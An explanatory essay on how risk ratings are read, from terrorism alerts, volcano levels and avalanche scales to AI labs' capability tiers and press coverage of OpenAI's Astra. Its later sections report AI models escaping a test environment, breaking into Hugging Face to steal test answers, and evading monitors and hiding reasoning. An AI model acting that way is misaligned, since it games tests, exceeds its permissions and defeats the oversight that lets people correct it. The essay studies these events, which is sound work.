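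The alert of August 2004 caused more public controversy. It came within days of the Democratic Party's convention, and the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, credited the intelligence behind it to the president's leadership. In a poll that week, 40 per cent of Americans thought increases in the level were at least partly political. The government lowered the level eight days after the election. None of this proves a political motive, and the alert was unusually specific about its targets. But when a government usually explains its alerts vaguely, people are likely to doubt it even when it has better reasons for one.

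In 2009 the homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, ordered a task force to review the colour-coded threat levels. According to its report, as quoted by the website Security Debrief, the system communicated poorly with the public, who were indifferent to it at best and, at worst, had a disturbing lack of confidence in it. The members agreed that the system needed reform but disagreed about whether to keep the colours.

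Officials were also reluctant to lower some levels. The national orange alerts all ended within a month, but in more than nine years the country never went below yellow, and flights stayed at orange from August 2006. When Carafano and Zuckerman wrote *The Current Threat Level* (2010), travellers had been hearing for over four years that the level was orange. People have little reason to keep listening to a rating that never changes, even if it is correct.

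### Alerts that expire

The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colour-coded levels in 2011, has no permanent level. Each alert has an expiry date, though the secretary of homeland security can extend, change or cancel the alert earlier if the threat changes, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. The department distributes a cancellation in the same way as the original alert, but it can't make television networks give the two equal prominence.

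Under the new system, an alert expires unless officials decide that the danger has lasted. The colour system kept a warning in place until someone decided that the danger had fallen and risked the blame if an attack followed. Expiry dates should make it harder to leave an alert in place through caution or neglect, as seems to have happened with flights. An alert that expires also needn't look like a downward move, because the government never has to announce that people are safer.

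At first the department went to the opposite extreme. By May 2015 it had issued no alerts under the new system, as Grossman (2015) noted in *The Problem of Warning*. Later that year it added bulletins, which are notices about the continuing threat. Los Angeles World Airports reproduces one that took effect on 9 November 2017 and was due to expire exactly six months later, and it lists another, from May 2017, as expired. The department called the threat "generational", so these dates look more like review deadlines than forecasts of when the danger will end. A reader who took a bulletin's expiry as good news would have been mistaken if another was about to follow.

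### Other countries' levels

France and Spain avoided some of the American confusion by making each level a response plan. As Shapiro and Cohen describe it, a French level committed the authorities to particular measures, such as extra checks at government buildings or replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags. These levels were safeguard tiers, so lowering the level meant removing some of the measures, and people could see whether that had happened.

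Britain kept its levels secret until August 2006, and its policy was to warn the public only of a specific threat that people could protect themselves against. Its more recent announcements have plainly given reasons for changes. In November 2020, after attacks in France and Austria, the level went up from Substantial to Severe. The home secretary, Priti Patel, called this a precaution and said it was not a response to a specific threat. When the level came back down in February 2021, Patel explained that attacks in Europe had lost momentum since the autumn, but added that terrorism remained one of the most direct risks to national security.

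The British wording, unlike the American colours, included a reason for each move and a reminder that the lower tier was still serious. It described the first move as precautionary and attributed the second to fewer attacks abroad, not better protection at home. The level returned to Severe in November 2021, after a bomb exploded outside a Liverpool hospital, and to Substantial the following February. Anyone who followed all four moves had good reason not to treat any one of them as the start of a trend.

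## The record of volcano, storm and avalanche warnings

Researchers can check whether eruptions followed the changes that observatories made to volcano alert levels, because those changes have no effect on the volcano. They can do something similar for storms and avalanches. Terrorism alerts are harder to check because they may scare off the attackers.

### How often an eruption followed

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) tracks the alert levels for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013, from 30 days before each eruption until its end.

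| What the observatory did | Name in the study | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed the level | Missed | 75 | 39% |
| Raised it only after the eruption began | Too late | 76 | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | Premature | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to high alert | Almost | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level | Timely | 10 | 5% |

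Only 38 of the 194 eruptions, about one in five, came after a rise in alert level that was still in force. Anyone who waited for a rise before taking precautions would usually have waited too long.

The record looks better when measured by how often an eruption followed an upward move. About 59 alerts, a third of the total, were for unrest that died down without an eruption. Another 43 alerts came before an eruption, including five that observatories withdrew too soon. An eruption therefore followed roughly four in ten of the upward moves that observatories made in advance. The true proportion is probably lower, because the sample leaves out volcanoes that never erupted in the period, along with any alerts issued for them.

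Winson and colleagues don't regard the 59 as mistakes, because reports from the time showed that the volcanoes were restless, and most alert levels describe unrest without explicitly forecasting an eruption. By that standard, 55 per cent of all alerts were appropriate. That figure is useful for checking whether an observatory applied its scale correctly, but a villager deciding whether to leave would care more about the four in ten.

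The same counts suggest that an eruption was several times more likely than usual just after an alert level was lowered. About 64 times, observatories raised a level and then lowered it without an eruption in between, and in five of those cases (8 per cent) an eruption began within about a month of the lowering. The average volcano in the sample erupted about once every seven and a half years, or in about 1 per cent of months. The normal rate was somewhat higher than that, because many of the records covered less than the full 24 years, and five eruptions are a very small sample.

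Observatories did better with large eruptions, anticipating about 30 per cent of them. They also did better at volcanoes with closed vents, anticipating 29 per cent of eruptions there compared with 15 per cent at open vents. Magma has to break through rock at a closed vent, which tends to produce stronger signals. But 42 per cent of alerts at closed vents were not followed by an eruption, compared with 28 per cent at open ones, probably because magma often rises part of the way and stops. Observatories anticipated more eruptions where they had more equipment, with 43 per cent anticipated at volcanoes that had three or four seismometers nearby and better supporting instruments, compared with 14 per cent at those that had one or two seismometers.

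Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion about which eruptions are predictable in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*. They studied 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes and counted a forecast as successful if the observatory issued a formal warning before the eruption began. Even limited monitoring could detect early signs of large eruptions at some volcanoes with long quiet periods, but small eruptions at frequently active volcanoes were much harder to forecast.

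Winson and colleagues recommend raising alert levels more freely, because missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. That comparison leaves out the main drawback of their advice, which is more alerts without an eruption. There were already about 59 of those. The advice is probably still right, because a missed eruption can kill people, while false alarms seem to reduce people's response to later warnings only modestly. Winson and colleagues also suspect that some observatories hold back from raising levels for fear of alarming the public or putting off tourists, but they infer this from the pattern of late alerts, which poor equipment could also explain.

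Observatories don't always apply a scale as its definitions suggest. In 2013 Indonesian scientists kept Sinabung below the top level while it was sending ash 7 to 10 kilometres into the air, because there was little risk to people on the ground. They raised it to the top level only when a lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse, to keep evacuations in proportion to the risk. They were using the scale to rate the danger to people, so anyone comparing the level with the ash columns would have thought they were late.

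### Whakaari at level 2

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano 48 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand. Guides had been taking tourists to the edge of its crater lake for about thirty years. In late 2019, scientists detected more gas and more small earthquakes than usual. GNS Science, the institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, raised the alert level from 1 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the tours continued. On 9 December the volcano erupted with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two died, and all the others were seriously injured.

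The move from level 1 to level 2 did carry information. In a later High Court appeal, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, the judge, Moore (2025), noted that New Zealand's levels are not explicit forecasts, but that such a move necessarily implies a higher probability of eruption. The move changed little because nobody's plans required them to do much differently at level 2. White Island Tours, the main operator, told the Bay of Plenty Times that level 2 was within its operating guidelines and that it had taken visitors at that level before. The company dealt more directly with GNS from level 3 upwards.

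On New Zealand's scale, level 3 means that an eruption has started. GeoNet's *Volcanic Activity Bulletins* later announced a move to level 3 because Whakaari had begun to erupt small amounts of ash continuously. Level 2 is therefore the most serious warning the scale allows before an eruption, but someone who sees "2 out of 5" could easily think there are several more warnings to come.

The authorities had no firm rule for level 2 either. The regional emergency plan listed tasks for each level and included a standard message urging operators to consider the latest information carefully before deciding whether to visit. If the danger became too great, the preferred option under the plan was to agree with the operators that they would stop visiting. Geoff Kilgour, a GNS volcanologist, told the Bay of Plenty Times that no government agency would prevent someone from going to the island.

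At the inquest in September 2026, the former chief pilot of Volcanic Air Safaris accepted that the company had relied too much on the alert levels, according to Tourism Ticker's *Inquest*. White Island Tours had read a GNS bulletin, issued six days before the eruption, as reassurance that its tours could continue. Operators who have since pleaded guilty to safety offences have a motive to blame the warnings, but their account fits what White Island Tours said within days of the eruption.

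The tourists depended on the operators to explain the level. According to SBS's *'Astonishing failures'*, one survivor told the trial that guides had "mentioned level two but said it was nothing to worry about". Tourism Ticker reports that three survivors told the inquest they hadn't understood the risks. It isn't clear that anyone told the tourists the level had recently gone up, and if nobody did, they had no chance to react to the change.

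In the New Zealand District Court's *WorkSafe v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023), the safety regulator WorkSafe argued that the company leasing the island could reasonably have reviewed the known hazards whenever GNS changed the alert level or issued a bulletin. The court convicted the company, but the High Court of New Zealand (2025) held that the company didn't owe the duty in question, because merely granting tour operators access was not enough to create one. WorkSafe's suggestion is still sensible for whoever runs the tours, since a change too small to justify closing can still justify a review.

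### The same level after the eruption

Three days after the fatal eruption, GNS lowered the level to 2. Kilgour (2019), in *Whakaari/White Island eruption*, explained that there had been no further eruption, but also reported that volcanic tremor had risen overnight to very high levels. In a later bulletin, *Whakaari/White Island eruption*, issued while the level was still 2, GeoNet called an eruption "unlikely" and put the chance of one in the next 24 hours at 30 to 40 per cent.

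Before the eruption, level 2 must usually have meant a daily chance of eruption well below 30 per cent. At that rate, the volcano would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of staying quiet for even the last two weeks before 9 December. So level 2 meant more danger when the alert came down to it than when it went up to it, as in the worked example without drift. The people in the 2018 avalanche experiment who judged level 3 to be worse after level 4 would have been right here.

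New Zealand's definitions make this likely. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions in progress, so the level has to come down when an eruption stops, even if another may be about to start. The move to level 2 was correct, but anyone who took it as an all-clear would have been wrong. The word "unlikely" could also have misled people, because a 30 per cent chance is less than even but still a very high risk for someone about to walk into a crater.

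More recently, Whakaari's alert level has also reflected scientists' limited ability to monitor the volcano. GNS lost access to the island after WorkSafe laid charges, and it can no longer maintain its instruments there. When GeoNet lowered the level to 2 in June 2025, it said the level partly reflected this uncertainty and warned that activity could escalate with little or no notice. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* (2026) reports that the level stayed at 2 in 2026, despite a general decline in gas since December 2024, because there was no monitoring on the island. The rating is partly precautionary, and new instruments could lead to a lower level even if the volcano had not changed.

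### Eruptions without an upward move

Whakaari had also erupted on 27 April 2016, while at level 1. According to Moore, a surge of ash, gas and rock covered 95 per cent of the tourist trail. Nobody was there because it was about ten at night.

Mount Ontake in Japan erupted just before noon on Saturday 27 September 2014, when many hikers were near the summit, and 63 of them died or were never found. The volcano was at level 1, the lowest of Japan's five alert levels, then labelled "normal". The Japan Meteorological Agency had detected a burst of small earthquakes about two weeks earlier, but it did not see enough other evidence of an approaching eruption to raise the level. In 2015 the agency replaced "normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active.

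Both eruptions were steam explosions, which happen when magma or volcanic gas heats underground water. According to Tourism Ticker, a court-appointed expert told the Whakaari inquest in 2026 that such eruptions can come with little or no warning. An observatory may therefore see no signs that would lead it to raise the alert level beforehand.

An unchanged low level is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the level rises before only one eruption in five, the absence of a rise should lower a person's estimate of the chance of an eruption by a fifth at most, for example from 1 per cent a month to about 0.8 per cent. People may well have inferred a far larger reduction from the label "normal".

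### Hurricane Florence

Hurricane Florence weakened from Category 4 to Category 1 in the few days before it made landfall in North Carolina on 14 September 2018. The categories measure only sustained wind speed, and Florence was so large and slow that it dropped more than 30 inches of rain on parts of the state. Flooding from the rain killed far more people than the wind did.

The downgrades accurately reflected weaker winds and the lower danger from them, but the category contained no information about the rain. Officials feared that people would take the lower category to mean the whole storm was less dangerous, and they urged residents not to relax. Their warnings are evidence of what experienced emergency managers expected, but not of how many people stayed at home because the category had dropped. People may also have stayed because they had nowhere to go, or because they had decided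 to before the storm weakened. To measure the category's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who knew the same rain forecast but had heard different things about the storm's earlier categories.

Whakaari and Florence show two ways to misread a lowered rating. At Whakaari, the level dropped while the danger of another eruption was still high. With Florence, the danger that the scale measured had fallen, but the greater danger was one the scale doesn't cover.

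### Do people think the steps are equal?

Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023), in *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, surveyed 3,195 people who spend time in the North American backcountry in winter. Participants used sliders to rate the severity of each of the five danger levels from 0 (no hazard) to 100 (widespread, large avalanches reaching the valley floor). Of the 2,684 who gave usable answers, 65 per cent spaced the levels roughly evenly and 28 per cent made the steps smaller towards the top. Only 7 per cent made them larger, although researchers estimate that the danger grows two to four times with each level.

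When someone assumes that danger rises by equal steps, how they misjudge a change depends on which levels they judge correctly. Suppose the danger triples with each level, from 1 unit at level 1 to 81 units at level 5. One person knows how dangerous levels 1 and 5 are and spaces the others evenly between them. Another knows how dangerous levels 1 and 2 are and assumes that every later step is the same size as the first.

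| Move | Actual increase in danger | Increase assumed by someone who knows levels 1 and 5 | Increase assumed by someone who knows levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 to 5 | 54 | 20 | 2 |

Both people badly underestimate the increase in danger at the last step. But the first overestimates the danger at levels 2, 3 and 4, so believing that the steps are equal doesn't always make people too relaxed about the current level. The second underestimates the danger at every level above 2. Regular users could plausibly make this second mistake, because forecasters assign the lower levels far more often and people know them best.

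The sliders may exaggerate the misunderstanding. Some participants may have known that the danger multiplies but spaced the levels evenly because they treated severity like the decibel scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples. The Scottish survey by Ebert and colleagues is better evidence because its participants estimated the probability of triggering an avalanche. Their answers still rose in nearly a straight line. On average, they thought the probability at Very High was only 1.27 times the probability at High, and only 11 per cent gave answers in which every step was larger than the one before.

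Experience didn't help people read the scale much better. Morgan and colleagues found that people with professional avalanche training were no more likely than others to think that the steps between danger levels get larger. Most backcountry users rarely see an avalanche, so they get little feedback to correct their reading of the scale.

The misunderstanding also didn't predict what people said they did. About 91 per cent of participants said a rating of Extreme would by itself keep them out of the backcountry, and 62 per cent said they stayed away at both High and Extreme. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people may be following the travel advice attached to each level rather than their own sense of the danger. If so, someone can underestimate how much the danger rises from Considerable to High and still stay at home. Participants were describing their usual behaviour, and most had heard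 of the survey through social media and avalanche websites, so they may be more careful than other backcountry users and may have overstated their caution.

Five of 35 participants who don't normally read avalanche forecasts ranked Considerable above High when asked to put the names of the five danger levels in order. They would mistake a rise from Considerable to High for an improvement. The sample is small, but an issuer could easily prevent this mistake by printing the level's number beside its name.

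The higher levels are also harder to forecast. Morgan and colleagues cite a comparison of forecasts in the Canadian Rockies with forecasters' assessments of actual conditions the next day. Ratings of Low were right 84 per cent of the time, High 55 per cent and Extreme 11 per cent. Forecasters used Extreme so rarely that the last figure must be based on only a few cases. Every wrong forecast of Extreme is too high, since there is no level above it. So a reader should take a move to the top level very seriously, but expect that conditions may turn out to be a level lower.

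### How far the comparison with AI goes

Winson and colleagues studied about a hundred early alerts and 194 eruptions. AI developers have announced only a few moves to a higher tier, and the severe harms that OpenAI's tiers are meant to prevent have not occurred.

Waiting for such harms would be a slow and terrible way to test the ratings. Suppose one group thinks that Critical models carry no risk of severe harm, and another thinks that each carries a 2 per cent risk per year. Even if the second group is right, there is an 82 per cent chance that ten such models will cause no severe harm in a year. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should still give the second a 45 per cent chance after such a year.

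A year without an incident is also harder to interpret for AI than for a volcano. The model may have been unable to do what the lab feared, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable of misusing the model may have tried. Terrorism alerts have the same problem.

Later tests of the models' capabilities would provide a better check. Researchers could count how many precautionary ratings a lab later confirms. They would also need to count the models that met a threshold while rated below it, which are the equivalent of missed eruptions. These are harder to count, because a lab has little commercial reason to keep testing an old model for dangers it didn't find the first time. Winson and colleagues similarly couldn't count the episodes of unrest for which no observatory had raised the alert level.

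The volcano percentages don't apply to AI, because the one-in-five rate at which observatories anticipated eruptions is partly due to steam explosions and missing seismometers. The way people used the alert levels is more likely to carry over. A company whose security plan mentions only Critical could treat High, already a serious rating, as business as usual, as the tour operators treated level 2.

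People could also underrate a move from High to Critical by assuming the tiers are evenly spaced. OpenAI's definitions imply a large difference between the two but don't quantify it. Avalanche forecasts partly address this problem by pairing each level with advice that people can follow without knowing how much the danger increases between levels. OpenAI's tiers set out what the company must do, so the public has to work out what a change means for them.

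## How tier announcements by AI labs were received

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had announced only a few moves to a higher risk tier. Most were precautionary, so the most important words in the announcements were hedges such as "not yet determined" and "cannot rule out". Journalists and experts did not always repeat these hedges when they passed on the news. Their reports are evidence of which parts of an announcement reached the headlines and how specialists interpreted it, but none measured what ordinary readers understood. Several of the announcements also came amid other alarming news about AI.

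### Anthropic activates ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections. Its policy required the higher standard for any model that reached a capability threshold and for any model the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one, so uncertainty alone was enough to move a model up a tier.

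Anthropic gave readers several reasons not to be surprised by its move to ASL-3. When it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that ASL-2 was enough but warned that models in the near future might need more. It had also ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3, which put an upper limit on its concern. And it acted early partly to develop and refine the protections before it needed them, which a company could sensibly do even if it expected the model to fall below the threshold.

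The safeguards on use also covered less than the name of the tier suggests. Anthropic aimed them only at long, multi-step help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not try to block every way around the safeguards, or to withhold facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The announcement did not support the conclusion that Opus 4 was more dangerous or better protected in general, though someone who heard only that Anthropic had raised its safety level might have concluded either.

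### "High capability" turns into "high risk"

OpenAI told the public about its first High rating in cybersecurity before it had a model to rate. In a blog post of 10 December 2025, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High capability. Its models' scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November, and it expected the rise to continue.

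Three news reports on OpenAI's announcement replaced "high" capability with "high" risk. Coulton (2025), in a short Bloomberg item titled *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, kept the planning assumption. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* and Reuters' *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* (2025) also made the claim more certain.

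| Where the words appeared | How certain | What was "high" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | Planning as though models "could reach" it | Capability |
| Coulton's headline | Planning as though models "can pose" it | Risk |
| First sentence of the Reuters story | "could pose" | Risk |
| Axios' headline | "likely pose" | Risk |
| Reuters' headline | "pose" | Risk |

The added certainty did little harm, because OpenAI expected its models to keep improving and "likely" was a fair inference. Two months later, the company started treating a model as High. The change from capability to risk was worse, because it gave readers no reason to think that safeguards might keep the risk low.

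ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in newer AI models*, an article for American lawyers, misread OpenAI's warning that people might use its models to break into other systems. It opened by saying that newer versions of ChatGPT "could be at risk for cybersecurity breaches", though it later quoted OpenAI's sentence about capability correctly. A lawyer who believed the opening might have stopped putting client documents into ChatGPT and done nothing about the security of the firm's own network.

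OpenAI is partly to blame for journalists confusing "High capability" with "High risk", because it uses the two terms interchangeably itself. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model released in February, describes the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity and, in two places, as "High risk" in biology and chemistry.

### The first model treated as High

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no "definitive evidence" that it had. It relied on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model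 to pass them all.

On two of the three tests, however, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched the older model on the hacking puzzles and scored 90 per cent on the web applications, compared with 87. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen just short of the consistency OpenAI wanted. The public saw a model enter a new tier, which looks like a large step, but at least part of the change was a small improvement that crossed a threshold. In the worked example without drift, most scores that cross a threshold also land only slightly beyond it.

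*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The company's own safety report had made a weaker, hedged claim.

The loudest critics focused more on what the rating obliged OpenAI to do than on how dangerous the model was. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that for models rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Since January, California law had required large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks, so the group argued that the release was illegal.

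OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Nolan's article doesn't settle who was right, and Fortune changed the article's headline to show that OpenAI disputed the allegation.

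As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as High, but critics still held the company to everything they thought High required, just as they would have if tests had confirmed the rating. A lab that expects this has a reason to avoid precautionary ratings, apart from any fear that false alarms would make its later warnings less credible.

### Had other models already reached Critical?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

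For *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked experts whether the breach meant that OpenAI's models were Critical. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" they were. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed, based on "a plain reading" of the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the breach did not reach the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The company would not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard.

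The definition leaves room for disagreement. A Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. One successful break-in also doesn't show that a model could break into many such systems. But these critics had already concluded, two weeks before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, that the company had probably passed its highest threshold. The announcement would have looked to them like a late warning, similar to the volcano alerts that observatories raised only after an eruption had begun.

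### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The announcement described a "potential shift in capabilities" and quoted the definition of Critical. OpenAI listed the steps it was taking in response, including a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

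The lab did not publish any test scores or say how likely it thought a Critical rating was. Its own headline, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, also left out the hedge. An editor who read only that headline could reasonably have thought that critical capabilities had arrived.

Four searches of a news collection and two of the web returned 16 headlines dated 7 to 11 August about the announcement. The total excludes undated pages and includes a headline only once if several sites carried it.

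| How the headline treated the tier | Number | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| Named Critical, with a hedge | 5 | "may possess", "potential", "possible", "may be", "may hit" |
| Named Critical, without a hedge | 3 | "over 'critical' cyber risk", "hits", "because of its critical cybersecurity capabilities" (in Spanish) |
| Named no tier | 8 | "cyber concerns", "security worries", "risks of cyber attacks" |

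Among the hedged headlines, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) and Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) stayed closest to OpenAI's meaning. ANI's *OpenAI Flags Potential Critical Cyber Risks in Upcoming Astra Model* (2026) and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) kept the uncertainty but described a risk rather than a capability. Ali's *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private* (2026) was probably the most informative, because Ali also told readers that they could not check the evidence.

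iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) made the firmest claim, although the site's summary of the story kept the phrase "cannot rule out". Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) and Europa Press's *OpenAI pausa las actividades internas de su modelo en desarrollo Astra* (2026) also treated it as established that Astra had reached the Critical tier.

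Three of the eight headlines that named the tier dropped the hedge. This count is only illustrative. Even a random sample of eight would be compatible with a true share of between about 9 and 76 per cent, and this sample was not random, because search engines rank some outlets and wordings higher than others.

All three unhedged headlines gave Critical as the reason OpenAI had paused or slowed its work. Only one of the five hedged headlines mentioned any action by the company. If hedging and mentioning the company's actions were unrelated, a split this uneven would still happen about one time in 14, so it may be a coincidence. A plausible explanation is that "OpenAI pauses work because its model is critical" is easier to follow than "OpenAI pauses work because it cannot show that its model is not critical."

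### What the other headlines reported

Of the 16 headlines, 12 mentioned something OpenAI had done and only eight mentioned the tier. The eight that left out the tier all reported an action, including *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, and *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* (Chen, 2026). Editors seem to have found the pause more newsworthy than the classification behind it. That may have served readers well, since a delay is a signal that requires a greater sacrifice from OpenAI than announcing a tier.

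Some headlines that left out the tier could still mislead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Halts New Model Rollout Due to Security Worries* (2026) overstated the pause, which covered only some internal activities. Kitson's *OpenAI halts Astra projects due to risks of cyber attacks* (2026) could suggest that someone was about to attack OpenAI, much as the ABA Journal had suggested that ChatGPT was vulnerable.

At least six of the eight articles whose headlines named no tier used "cannot rule out" or similar wording when they first mentioned the Critical tier, so people who read past the headline usually found the hedge. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) was an exception. It began by reporting that OpenAI had assessed Astra's capabilities as "critical" and gave the company's actual wording two sentences later. Muncaster was writing for security professionals,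 so articles for specialists do not always put the hedge first.

OpenAI later decided that Astra was Critical, as the unhedged headlines had reported, but those headlines were wrong about what OpenAI knew on 7 August. If further tests had put Astra below the threshold, people who had read that it "may be" Critical would have understood that the tests had settled an open question, while those who had read that it "hits" Critical would have seen an unexplained retreat and might have suspected OpenAI of giving in to commercial pressure.

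Many headlines also implied that the rating had caused the slowdown, but it was also partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by other models. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was already slowing its research to improve security. OpenAI later explained that it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident.

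### How specialists and officials responded

Muncaster quoted three security specialists who reached different conclusions. Matt Sayar of ArmorCode welcomed OpenAI's caution but told organisations to keep repairing critical systems and to do it faster. Nick Mo of Ridge Security argued that models anyone can download already have similar capabilities, so restricting access mostly hurts legitimate customers. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the extra safeguards but did not trust OpenAI to police itself, and called for outside oversight.

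If Mo were right, readers could learn little about the danger to the rest of the world from one lab's move from High to Critical, because attackers could already do the same things with other tools. But the article gives no evidence that downloadable models were near the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's own earlier models had all been rated lower. All three men also work for companies that sell security products or services, which may have influenced their advice. Muncaster reports that most experts welcomed OpenAI's decision.

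All three took Critical as news about what attackers might soon be able to do, or about whether OpenAI deserved trust. None read it as a warning of a particular attack, which is how someone used to Britain's terrorism levels might have read it. That is reassuring, but people who work in cybersecurity are the least likely to make that mistake.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, presented the announcement as precautionary, writing that the company was "erring on the side of caution". Constantin quoted this but asked whether the caution had come too late, since OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in three weeks. Altman treated it mainly as a delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quotes a post in which he said the company needed "a little longer to do this safely", but "hopefully not too long". Someone who read only that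 post would have expected a release soon, regardless of the test results.

Official reactions are harder to identify than the coverage suggests. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official was commenting on the delay and OpenAI's cooperation, not on how dangerous Astra was. The administration was already working on a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on it that week.

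Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called for the AI Kill Switch Act to be passed in a television interview on the Thursday, the day before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, and members of Congress had introduced it in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on his website, reports the announcement and his call together, which might give the impression that Astra had prompted him to demand a new law.

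In the fortnight before 7 August, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Meta made a similar admission on 5 August. Anyone who became more worried that weekend, or keener on regulation, could have been reacting to those events. Researchers had the same difficulty with terrorism alerts.

### From "might" to "meets"

Some coverage remained tentative. On 18 August, 11 days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) still reported that Astra "may have reached" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI itself dropped the hedge, saying, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

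This time OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

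These are strong results, although the examples come from only a few kinds of software, while the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also described the threshold in plainer language than before. The formal definition requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the plain version says "without a person guiding each step", which is a little easier to satisfy. The announcement included both, so careful readers could compare them, but a journalist would probably use the plain one.

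In the same announcement, OpenAI said it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Judging by that test alone, the expected harm per attempt would be lower with Astra unless a successful attempt did nearly five times as much harm as one with Sol.

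Real attackers can try many times, and a more capable model may attract more of them, so this calculation can't show whether residual risk rose or fell. The label Critical doesn't convey this uncertainty, or that Astra's safety results were mixed. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model was better than Sol at controlling what it revealed in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. But in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, whereas Sol had tried to in 56 per cent of runs.

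### "Releases it anyway"

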